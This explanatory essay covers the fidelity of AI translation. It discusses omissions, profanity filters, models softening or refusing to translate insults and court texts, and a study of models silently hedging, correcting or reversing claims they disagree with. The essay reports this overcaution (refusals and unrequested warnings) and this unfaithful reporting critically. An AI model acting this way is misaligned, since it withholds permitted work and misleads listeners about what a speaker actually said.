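Emerson (2026) is more hopeful. In *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column of 3 December, he presents AI translation as a good news story and reasons that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The stakes there are high, but that doesn't make the speech hard to translate. Many of the questions are short and predictable, such as where it hurts and when it started. A mother's account of how her child came to fall down the stairs is more like Ding's interview, and so is much of what people say to a social worker or a therapist. Staff may also judge that the translation worked because the exchange was quick and seemed clear, but only a comparison with the original speech would show whether anything was lost.

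Whether a tool's errors are acceptable also depends on the alternative. Pulse Today's *GPs warned against relying on Google Translate amid lack of interpreters* reports on a University of Limerick review that describes the tool as a risk to patients but finds that doctors use it because interpreters often aren't available. For a Spanish speaker who would otherwise have to rely on gestures, an app that gets one passage in seven seriously wrong could still be an improvement. It would be a bad choice for explaining the risks of an operation if an interpreter could come tomorrow.

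### When leaving something out is worse

Ding argues that equal scores do not mean equal risk. A distortion can misinform listeners with nothing in the translation to reveal the error, whereas an omitted detail leaves them knowing less. The study did not test what listeners understood, so this is an inference from the types of error.

Under this scoring, an interpreter who drops ten items from various lists loses 2.0 points, while a system that reports a non-existent leak at Anthropic loses 1.0 if the raters treat it as a single major error. The system scores better, but a journalist in the audience would have been much safer with the interpreter.

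Some older cases point the same way. In 2017, Facebook's automatic translation turned a Palestinian construction worker's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him, as the interpreter's blog rpstranslations (2026), in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, recounts. No officer who knew Arabic had looked at the original. If Facebook had shown no translation at all, the police would have had to find someone to read it. During a traffic stop in Pennsylvania the following year, Google Translate left some of a driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. That was a worse translation by most standards, but at least the officer could see that it had failed. (He searched the luggage and the car anyway, and the courts suppressed the evidence.)

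This argument assumes that the listener notices the gap, but an omission usually leaves no sign. Suppose a patient says, "I've had this cough for two weeks, and I'm allergic to penicillin." If the doctor hears only about the cough, she has no reason to think that the patient said anything else, and she may well prescribe penicillin. That omission is far worse than changing "two weeks" to "three weeks", which would distort what the patient said but probably do no harm.

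It makes more sense to classify an error by what the listener hears than by whether words are missing, so a dropped "not" counts as a distortion rather than an omission. For example, if "Do not take this with aspirin" becomes "Take this with aspirin", the patient hears the opposite instruction.

One way to do so is to ask whether the shortened version still follows from what the speaker said. When Sunak spoke of "raw computing power", System B mistook "raw" for "real" and System E mistook it for "rule", and both translated the wrong word. Ding points out that a human interpreter unsure of the adjective would probably have said just "computing power". That is vaguer than the source but still true to it. The instruction about aspirin fails this test, but the doctor's version of the cough passes it, so passing isn't enough to make an omission safe.

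Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, imagines a system that translates a patient's description of chest tightness as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The doctor assumes the symptom is benign and delays further tests. Pressure in the chest is a kind of discomfort, so the translation is vague rather than exactly false. Like the interpreter who says "computing power", the system replaces a specific expression with a general one, but the doctor would have acted on the missing detail and Sunak's audience probably wouldn't have.

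Distorting what someone said is usually worse than leaving part of it out, because distortion is harder to notice and the details that good interpreters drop tend not to matter. But omission can be worse when a decision depends on the missing words. An interpreter who knows the purpose of the conversation can often recognize those cases, while a translation earbud often can't. This is a reason not to train translation systems to imitate the strategic omissions of conference interpreters, at least for use in clinics.

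A system that is unsure of a word can guess, say something vaguer, or tell the listener that it missed something. Today's systems mostly guess. Lopez Vera calls this a "confidence illusion" because the output sounds equally assured whether it is right or wrong. Spoken warnings would be most useful for negations, doses, allergies and conditions, where a doctor could take a few seconds to ask the patient to repeat the missing words.

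## Toning down insults, swearing and threats

A translation system can recognise every word of an insult and still not convey it. Some products bleep out swear words, and some language models swap them for milder ones or refuse to translate the sentence. Unlike a hurried interpreter's errors, these changes usually come from someone's wish to avoid giving offence.

### Four ways to treat an insult

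A trainee in a restaurant kitchen relies on a translation earbud to understand the head chef. The chef shouts, "Touch my knives again, you useless shit, and I'll break your fingers." The system could translate this in full, leave out words and mark the gap, substitute a euphemism without telling the trainee, or refuse to translate it.

| Treatment | What the trainee hears | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
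| Full rendering | "Touch my knives again, you useless shit, and I'll break your fingers." | The chef is furious, has insulted him and has threatened to hurt him |
| Marked gap | "Touch my knives again, you useless [bleep], and I'll break your fingers." | The same threat, plus an insult whose strength he has to guess |
| Silent euphemism | "Please don't use my knives again, or I'll be very annoyed." | The chef is fussy about his knives |
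| Refusal | "I can't translate that sentence." | The chef said something that the system won't translate |

The trainee loses little from the bleep, since the threat is intact and he can tell that the missing word was rude. The euphemism leaves him worst off, because he may cheerfully answer "No problem, chef", which the chef could easily take for mockery.

A refusal gives him even less of what the chef said, but it doesn't mislead him, and he can ask a colleague. The system has to announce the refusal, though, because if the earbud just goes quiet, he can't tell a refusal from a lost connection.

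### Profanity filters

LiveVoice provides live captions and AI translation for audiences. Its *Profanity filter* describes an optional setting, still in beta, that replaces offensive words with asterisks in captions and a short bleep in translated speech. The company's main reason is that speech recognition can produce offensive words by mistake. If a speaker pronounces "Google Sheet" badly, the system may transcribe it as "Google shit" and translate the swear word for the whole audience.

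The filter stops that translation, but the audience then hears "Google" followed by a bleep and will probably conclude that the speaker swore. The filter also bleeps speakers who meant to swear, because it detects only the word, not whether the speaker intended it.

A narrower filter could act only when a swear word appears in the translation but not in the source. That would catch offensive mistranslations and leave real swearing alone. It wouldn't catch the "Google Sheet" error, though, because that error is already in the transcript the translation model receives.

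DeepL Voice automatically replaces profanity with asterisks in its captions and transcripts, including downloaded ones. It sometimes masks neighbouring words too, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, and it can mask a name it misheard. So asterisks in a transcript don't prove that anyone swore, and an employee who wanted to use the transcript as evidence of abuse would find the swear words missing.

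AssemblyAI's *filter profanity from transcripts* describes a milder mask that keeps the word's first letter and length, so "shit" becomes "s***" and most readers can work it out. The filter deliberately leaves "crap" and "damn" alone, so the tenant's "damn heater" would come through unchanged. Developers who show live captions have to turn off the partial text that appears while a sentence is still in progress, or viewers may see the word before it is masked.

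Swear-word filters also miss many frightening statements, such as "I know where your daughter goes to school," which contains no swear words.

### When the model softens or refuses by itself

Companies train general-purpose language models to avoid offensive output. When such a model translates, it may also avoid a speaker's offensive language, even if nobody has turned on a filter.

*Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a talk given in Tilburg in July 2026, compared how Google Translate and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translated English subtitles containing hate speech and slurs into Italian. Google Translate didn't soften them. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised the offensive language when simply asked to translate. The latest versions in the comparison, which ran from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3, refused to complete the task. The study was qualitative, so it didn't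 measure how often each of these happens. Google now uses a Gemini model for live speech in its Translate app, and the talk's findings are a good reason to test whether that model translates insults without softening them, as the old Google Translate did.

Refusal depends heavily on training. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B, a small safety-trained model, translate online comments, many of them abusive, from 17 languages into English. They then trained a copy of the model further on translation and repeated the test. Refusals fell in every language. In five languages, people checked a sample of comments that an automatic detector had flagged as refused by the original model, and the retrained copy had produced a valid translation of every one. However, the detector had overcounted the original model's refusals in some languages. In the Arabic sample,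 only 40% of the flagged refusals were real.

A valid translation can still soften the abuse in the original. In 11 of the 17 languages, a program that detects toxic English did better on the retrained model's translations, which is some indirect evidence that they kept the abuse. Part of that gain came from fewer refusals.

Courts need translations of the kind of material that models avoid. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court between German, French, Italian and English, repeating each request three times. Most of the passages were about sexual offences or the abuse of children.

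| Model | Refused to translate | Added a warning or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate into German. The same request could also fail once and succeed the next time. A court that relied on such a system to interpret for a witness would hear or miss some sentences partly by chance. The models' added comments are also a problem, because one model called the events in a passage "horrific", a judgment that the court should make for itself.

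Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to score how far the models had sanitised the passages, but gave up because their three AI judges disagreed with one another. Subtle softening, such as a slightly milder verb, is much harder to identify reliably than a refusal.

### Evidence of silent softening

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) examines four collections of social-media posts with human translations. The guidelines for all four called for translating open swearing with an equivalent expression. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, tended to choose softer words unless told otherwise. One French user complained of "un réveil casse couille". The human translator wrote "a pain in the ass of a wake-up", while Gemma wrote "a rough awakening".

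Telling the model to keep profanity helped in this case, and it produced "a shitty wake-up". But the same instructions sometimes led Gemma to add swear words that weren't in the source. They also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more often, up to 8% of the time on two of the collections, so developers can't assume that a prompt instruction will fix the problem.

Nishimwe and colleagues give another example of such censoring. Somebody jokes about the only reason they haven't killed themselves after a boring game, and the softened version says they haven't "harmed" themselves. The change matters little in a joke, but if a caller to a helpline used the same verb and meant it, softening it could affect how urgently the listener responded.

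The largest study of softening tested paraphrase rather than translation. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 23,347 English sentences containing slang, slurs and obscenities, three times each. The prompt didn't ask for politer language. Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four categories, without knowing which were which.

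After paraphrasing, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo, and 51.6% had become informal. Among derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite. In one paraphrase, a homophobic slur used to address someone became "individual".

The model refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Someone who looked only at refusals would have concluded that it rarely interfered with offensive language.

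These figures probably overstate what would happen in translation. Paraphrasing calls for new wording, and only about half of the informal sentences stayed informal, so some of the shift comes from a general move toward formal language. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024. Still, a translation model has to choose new words for everything, so it has just as many opportunities to use a milder one.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond to requests to make hateful text less offensive. Swear words had little effect on whether the models refused. They refused more often when the text was more hateful overall or attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. If translation follows the same pattern, a model might translate a builder's cheerful swearing but refuse to translate a racist remark that its target has good reason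 to know about.

### The voice as well as the words

An insult can also lose its force even when every word is translated correctly. *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech-to-speech translation systems between Chinese and English, using drama, interviews, news and other recordings. An AI judge compared descriptions of the original and translated voices and scored from 1 to 5 how well the translation kept the kind of emotion, its intensity and the speaker's attitude. The scores correlated with those of human listeners.

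The cascades among them scored just 1.67 to 1.73 on emotion, although their words were the most accurate. Giving the synthesiser written instructions about the speaker's emotion made almost no difference. The end-to-end systems scored 3.10 to 3.82, so they clearly keep more of a speaker's emotion, though far from all of it. This partly answers the question of whether direct translation can carry anger as well as timbre.

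These averages cover every emotion, not only anger, but they suggest that a cascade could translate the chef's threat perfectly and still deliver it in a flat voice. The trainee might take it for a joke, or find it more sinister than the chef intended.

Spoken insults need a separate test because researchers often remove them from test material. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), which covers Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, used a filter for personal data and offensive content that discarded 185 single-turn examples for profanity, insults or slurs. This keeps unpleasant material out of a public dataset, but it also means that a system could soften every insult without lowering its score.

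It would be wrong to conclude that machines always flatten emotion. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared three language models' Italian translations of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* with a published human translation. They used a dictionary that scores words for emotion and picked the 20 most intense sentences in the human version. The models came close to the human version's intensity in only five or six of them. (The percentages printed beside these counts, 38% and 46%, would fit a total of 13 sentences, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

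In a second test, the researchers used two other systems to translate Italian science fiction from a fan-fiction site into English. Both translations used more emotional vocabulary than the source. Machine translation can therefore exaggerate emotion as well as mute it, and either error makes it harder to judge how angry a speaker is.

### Added and deleted toxicity

Researchers use "toxicity" for language that is hateful, abusive or profane. Added toxicity is toxic language that the translation introduces, as when Facebook turned "good morning" into "attack them". Deleted toxicity is toxic language in the source that the translation removes, as the euphemistic version does with the chef's insult.

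Developers have mostly measured added toxicity. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues translated more than 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages and found added toxicity in between 0% and 5% of translations, depending on the language. Their definition explicitly excludes deleted toxicity. A company would understandably start with added toxicity, because an obscenity the speaker never uttered is plainly the system's fault and can embarrass the company publicly, while a deleted insult rarely produces a complaint.

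In March 2026, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, reported on Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages. They checked two of these models and two older ones for added toxicity in 207 languages. A classifier gave each source sentence and each translation a toxicity score *z*, adjusted for its average score in that language. The added toxicity is the difference:

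Δ = *z*<sub>translation</sub> − *z*<sub>source</sub>

The test flagged a translation if Δ was above a set threshold and the classifier rated the translation more than 20% likely to be toxic. It flagged under 1.5% of translations for every model.

This is reassuring about invented insults, but the test can't detect softening. If a translation is milder than its source, Δ is negative and the test never flags it. The test sentences were also deliberately inoffensive, so they contained nothing to tone down.

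Alastruey and colleagues suggest that the models "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts", but their result supports only the claim that clean sentences stay clean. Testing whether the models also preserve offensive language would require offensive source sentences and a flag for large drops in the toxicity score.

### Matching strength is not softening

A literal translation can make swearing harsher than the speaker meant. Dictionaries translate *joder* as "fuck", but in Spain it is an everyday exclamation of annoyance, and "damn" may be closer if a grandmother says it on dropping a spoon. A literal translation can also hide swearing. The Quebec swear word *tabarnak* comes from the word for a church tabernacle, and an English listener who heard "tabernacle" would not know that the speaker was swearing.

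A fair test of softening is whether the rendition affects the listener less strongly than the source affects people who speak its language. Translating the grandmother's *joder* as "damn" isn't softening, because "damn" is milder than the dictionary's word but no milder than what she said, whereas "oh dear" would be milder than what she said.

One of Nishimwe's football posts, "dont fuck with Merica", shows the difference. The human translator used an ordinary German idiom for not picking a fight with someone (*leg dich nicht mit Merica an*). It has no swear word, so it is less coarse, but it is still a warning. Gemma's default version, *Störe Amerika nicht*, means "don't disturb America", which sounds like a polite request. When instructed to keep profanity, the model translated the English verb literally, which is crude but isn't the idiom most Germans would use.

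Some offensive language has no good equivalent in the target language. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to keep online posts offensive when translating them from Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. They gave GPT-4o mini example translations that people had chosen for their tone. On a scale of 1 to 5, evaluators gave its translations 4.09 in Malay and 3.83 in Chinese, but only 2.49 in Tamil. They noticed softened insults and polite substitutes in the Tamil versions. Even the human-approved Tamil examples scored only 3.30. Ge and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of Tamil evaluators and partly to Singlish slang that has no direct Tamil equivalent. They also say the volunteers who chose the examples were sensitive to harmful content and held their own translations to stricter moral standards,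 so some of the softening may have come from people.

Describing a change as cultural adaptation can also hide real softening. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) tested five awkward business emails that GPT-4.5 translated from American English into Japanese. Japanese readers found the versions adapted to Japanese norms more appropriate than the plain translations, and were more willing to comply with the requests in them. That may be because the plain translations sounded ruder in Japanese than the originals did in English, so adapting them restored the right strength. But readers might equally have preferred the adapted versions because they were gentler than the originals. Finding out which is true would require asking Americans how firm the originals were and Japanese readers how firm the adapted translations were.

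### Keeping the peace

The case for softening is strongest when two strangers are angry and will never meet again. For example, after a minor collision, one driver calls the other a blind idiot. If the other driver's earbud translates this as "you should have looked", they may swap insurance details and go home. A full translation might start a fight, and it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know about the insult.

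Softening also spares people distress. A nurse who treats confused and frightened patients all day may hear dozens of insults from which she learns nothing useful. That is a good reason to let her choose a filter, but it doesn't justify a company choosing one for her without telling her.

But secretly toning down anger to keep the peace can make a conflict worse, because the listener misses the warning. The driver who hears the mild version may keep arguing with a man who is about to hit him, and the chef's trainee may borrow the knives again.

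Softened words can also conceal abuse. Suppose a social worker visits a couple and listens to the husband through an earbud. If he calls his wife a worthless bitch and the social worker hears only that he is annoyed with her, the social worker loses some of the evidence she came to find. Similarly, if the trainee hears only that the chef is fussy, he won't keep a record or complain to the owner, and he may blame himself for feeling uneasy around someone who seems polite.

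People also need to hear an insult to choose their own response, whether that is to answer back, laugh, leave, demand an apology or ignore it. Professional codes reflect this when they tell interpreters to repeat rude remarks.

Bleeping out swearing is a compromise, because the listener doesn't hear the word but still knows that the speaker is angry enough to swear. It may be less good at keeping the peace, because the listener may imagine something worse. In a threat, the content matters more than the coarse language, so a bleep long enough to cover "I'll break your fingers" would hide what the trainee needs to know.

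The studies of softening measured wording and tone, not what happened between people afterwards, so any estimate of how many fights softening prevents is a guess. Any peace it brings also may not last. Once the driver has calmed down, he may say, "I'm sorry I called you an idiot." Unless the earbud also removes the apology, the other man will hear it and not know what it refers to.

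## Correcting or reframing what the speaker said

At a clinic, a father tells a nurse in Portuguese, "Scientists have proved that the measles vaccine causes autism." He is wrong, and the language model translating for the nurse has almost certainly learned from text that contradicts him. It could translate his sentence without changing its meaning. It could turn "have proved" into "claim", or "scientists" into "discredited scientists". It could add "Large studies have found no such link" in the same voice as the rest, so that he seems to contradict himself. Or it could reverse the claim, so that she hears him say the vaccine does not cause autism.

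All of these except the first are reframing, which means presenting a statement differently from how the speaker did, for example by hedging, labelling or correcting it. The reversal is also a plain distortion. Reframing can also replace a loaded term with a neutral one. When an American politician attacks the "death tax", a listener who hears "estate tax" instead learns which tax he means but not what he thinks of it.

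The nurse needs to hear the father's actual sentence to learn what he is afraid of. If she hears the reversed version, she will assume he has no objection to the vaccine.

### Explaining is different

Suppose the father adds that his daughter will have the vaccine *no dia de São Nunca*, "on Saint Never's day". A mediator can replace this, like other idioms, with an equivalent such as "when hell freezes over". If he mentions the SUS, a mediator may say "Brazil's public health service", because any Brazilian would know what it stands for.

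One way to tell an explanation from a reframing is to ask what a nurse who shares the speaker's native language would have understood from his words. She would have understood "never" and "the public health service", so a mediator can supply both. Adding that large studies contradict him would be a reframing, because nothing he said implies it.

Slips of the tongue are harder to judge. If a finance director says "million" while pointing at a slide that says "billion", a conference interpreter might reasonably correct it, because everyone in the room can see what he meant. A court interpreter should leave such a slip alone, because it may matter. The father's case is different because he meant what he said.

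### Documents that differ in one claim

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models reframe claims that conflict with what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents averaged 264 words, and each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one contained a claim that the models would accept, such as that babies should sleep on their backs, and the other contained a conflicting claim, such as that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. If a model summarised only the first faithfully, the claim must have caused the difference.

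Of the pairs, 386 covered safety topics (health, scientific misinformation and social prejudice), 248 covered facts and mathematics, and 306 covered contested questions such as immigration policy, where the researchers expected models to have no firm view. The researchers asked 22 versions of language models from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model then sorted the summaries into eight types. On a sample of 100, its classification of each summary as faithful or unfaithful matched the majority of five human annotators every time.

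The table applies the eight types to a document stating that a large study confirmed babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. The summaries are invented.

| Behaviour | Example of a summary | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | The same sentence, followed by "(Note: this contradicts medical advice.)" | Yes |
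| Hedging | "A study claims that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial label | "A study wrongly concluded that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Added correction | "A study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, babies should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Recasting as fiction | "This is an imaginary study about how babies sleep." | No |
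| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent reversal | "A large study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

The separate disclaimer and the added correction contain much the same information, but the disclaimer stands apart from the summary, so a reader can tell that it comes from the model.

The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim − share when it disagrees

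A gap of zero would mean that the model reports claims equally well whether or not they match what it has learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 percentage points. It summarised 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7% of the others. The smallest gap was 3.8 points, for an early version of the open model Tulu 3 8B trained without safety examples. All the models summarised at least 94.5% of the agreeable documents faithfully, so they were able to do the task.

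Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version. By topic, the average gap was 30.7 points on safety, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and close to zero on contested questions. So models also reframe harmless errors, such as a wrong integral, but mostly don't reframe opinions.

The gap does not show how an unfaithful summary would affect a reader. Claude and a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 had similar gaps (32.3 and 31.2 points) but behaved very differently on safety topics. Claude silently reversed 1.3% of the documents it disagreed with and refused to summarise 46.6%, which lets the reader know that something is missing. Tulu silently reversed 46.9%, which leaves the reader believing that the study found the opposite of what it did.

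Some of the scoring is also strict, though that doesn't excuse silent reversals. The judging model's instructions list "according to the document" as a hedge, but a careful human summariser might well use that phrase about a surprising claim.

### Where the gap comes from

After a chat model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues studied a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation. Some developers add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as mathematical ones.

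For four models, the researchers could measure the gap after each stage.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in every case. In Tulu 3 70B, it also raised silent reversals of claims, the hardest kind of change to notice, from 6.2% to 46.9% on safety topics, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

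Zahraei and colleagues propose that models learn from preference data to avoid repeating dangerous falsehoods, even when someone has asked what a document says. The data favor helpful and harmless answers, so a faithful summary that repeats such a falsehood may be marked as the worse answer. In their account, the penalty for repeating the falsehood is also much larger than the penalty for a poor summary.

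They found some support for this in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Given pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers written from templates, it scored the faithful one higher 97.4% of the time on contested questions, 78.6% on safety topics, and only 23.1% on false everyday claims, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. When the researchers used summaries written by models instead of templates, it no longer scored the faithful ones higher on safety topics.

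In a controlled experiment that tested the role of safety data more directly, researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, one without examples of safety behaviour such as refusals and warnings. After preference training, the gap on safety topics was smaller without the safety data (32.9 points, compared with 40.4), but the gap on facts and mathematics was larger (25.0, compared with 20.8), so the overall gap barely changed, from 21.8 to 20.2. The model without safety data also scored far worse on safety tests.

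In Zahraei and colleagues' study, removing safety data from training closed less than a fifth of the faithfulness gap on safety topics. That is too little to support their claim that safety training is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on those topics. Most of the gap must have other causes, perhaps training that rewards models for stating what is true. A company that removed its safety data would lose a lot of protection for a small gain in fidelity.

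### Attempts to fix it

The simplest fix is to tell the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge or judgement of its own. With this instruction, ten of fifteen models became more faithful to documents they disagreed with, four became less faithful and one did not change. GPT-4o's faithfulness rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but it still turned one document's claim that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous into a finding that there was no evidence for this.

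Gemma 3 12B got worse because the instruction ruled out all comments, including disclaimers. On topics involving prejudice, the model had often repeated the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Under the instruction, the disclaimers disappeared, and the share of faithful summaries on those topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A developer who wants fidelity should therefore forbid changes to the source but still let the model comment separately.

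Asking models to reason before answering made many of them less faithful. For documents it disagreed with, Claude's share of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3%. It often replaced the summary with an argument that the document was fabricated or spreading misinformation, and it did this to many true claims as well.

Changing the training worked better than reasoning but did not eliminate the gap. The researchers reran preference training on a Tulu 3 model with 1,119 new pairs in which the faithful summary was always preferred, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the model became less safe or less capable.

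They also adjusted the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was writing. This raised its share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the effect collapsed when they made the adjustment about twice as strong. The result is interesting for researchers, but the method is still some way from being safe to use in a commercial earbud.

### From summaries to speech

The study tested summaries and similar text tasks. It did not test translation or speech, so anything it suggests about interpreting is an inference.

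There is a case for that inference, because companies now use general-purpose language models to translate, and those models go through the same kinds of training. The gap also persisted when the researchers asked open models a question about the document instead of requesting a summary, and it averaged 30.6 points on safety topics.

But a translation has to follow the source sentence by sentence, so a model has less freedom to choose its own words than in a summary. In the test closest to translation, models had to copy out the study's conclusion almost word for word. The gap for the preference-trained Tulu 3 70B was 2.5 points on this test, compared with 31.2 in summaries. Most other models also had small gaps. Claude was the exception at 45.4 points, its worst result on any task. A dedicated translation model may therefore reframe very little, but a general-purpose assistant asked to translate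 needs testing.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested text that is closer to how people talk than a research report is. They asked seven models to summarise 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses. The researchers think this is because the claims in the posts were less forceful than those in the invented studies.

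There were no matching posts with true claims, so some of the hedging may have nothing to do with disagreement. "The writer says" is a normal way to summarise a stranger's post, though it would be much odder in a first-person translation. Still, the result suggests that the nurse is more likely to hear the father's "have proved" weakened than reversed. She would also be less likely to notice the weakening, because a reversed claim would soon clash with the rest of the conversation.

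### Loaded terms and disputed names

There is less evidence from translation itself, but it shows that loaded terms do change. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated political texts between Hebrew and English. The terms studied included "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the biblical name the Israeli government uses for the West Bank. Claude and Gemini kept closer to the source, while ChatGPT-4 shifted texts to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew.

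The model is more likely picking the most common phrase in the language it is writing than following a fixed political agenda, which would presumably make it lean the same way in both directions. International news in English usually uses "the West Bank", while "Judea and Samaria" is widespread in Hebrew. Whatever the cause, the listener is misled. If an Israeli settler says "Judea and Samaria" and an American diplomat hears "the West Bank", the diplomat knows which land the settler means but misses that the settler is claiming it.

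Something similar may have happened at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, on 10 February 2025. NHK was streaming an English-language report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States, and Google's AI was translating the English subtitles into other languages in real time. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. According to a Yomiuri article in the AI Incident Database, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee noticed Chinese subtitles reading "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

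NHK shut the whole service down that day. It had run since 2020 and covered nine languages according to Yomiuri, or ten according to Jiji's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the service was inappropriate for the broadcaster because its translations were unstable, and that NHK urgently needed its own system.

Using the name Diaoyu made a Japanese public broadcaster use China's name for territory that Japan regards as its own. By one standard this was a good translation, since most Chinese readers know the islands by that name and would understand which ones were meant. But it didn't preserve the speaker's position.

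A rule that always produced "Senkaku" would fail as well. If the report had quoted a Chinese official who said "Diaoyu", changing the name would have attributed Japan's position to the official. The mediator has to keep the name each speaker used, which requires knowing who is speaking. This is difficult when subtitles are made from a single stream of text.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage around the world, describes changes that look more deliberate in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. It reports that language models refuse to translate some news articles, shift the tone of others and add their own comments. Its most worrying example is a Russian government statement that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. A model might translate this, then add in the same paragraph that the statement is false and serves to justify an unprovoked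 invasion. An analyst reading the translation would think that Moscow had admitted to lying. In more extreme cases, according to the GDELT Project, models rewrote Kremlin statements to condemn Putin.

Some of its examples are more troubling than others. It objects to changing "Biden" to "US President Biden", but an American audience would already know his title, so this is closer to explaining a reference. Changing "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies" loses more, because critics used the word with contempt and Biden's own team used it with pride, and the longer phrase conveys neither attitude.

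A second post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, considers a newsroom that translates a large stream of articles this way. Models refuse to translate articles about discrimination, indigenous peoples, women's issues and non-Western religions far more often than other news. Each translated article may be accurate, but the collection as a whole gives readers a misleadingly comfortable picture of the world.

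These observations come from one organisation. The posts give no counts and do not name the models, so they show that such changes can happen but give little indication of how often.

### Does a faithful translation spread falsehoods?

Some people would defend a system that corrects the father. A translator spreads a false claim to people it would not otherwise have reached, and a popular translation system could do this millions of times a day. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly. If a wellness influencer tells a live audience that bleach cures infections, and software translates it into thirty languages, the company behind the software has helped her reach people who may get hurt.

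That concern is serious, and it is strongest for large audiences with no expert in the room, but it is weak at the clinic. The nurse won't conclude that vaccines cause autism because a worried father said so, and she needs to know that he believes it. If the system silently corrects him, she loses the chance to answer him, and he goes home with the same belief.

Silent correction also protects speakers who don't deserve it, such as a minister who lies. If an AI interpreter corrected his false claims, he would seem honest to everyone who heard the translation. Foreign journalists would have no false claims to challenge, and voters abroad would be puzzled by the outrage at home.

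The model, rather than the speaker, may be wrong. If a speaker says the prime minister resigned this morning, a model trained last spring may have learned only that she is in office. Zahraei and colleagues found that models were most likely to override claims when they had a firm view, which can be out of date. A listener can recover from a mistaken note that follows the speaker's words, because the listener has heard both, but not from a mistaken correction that has replaced them.

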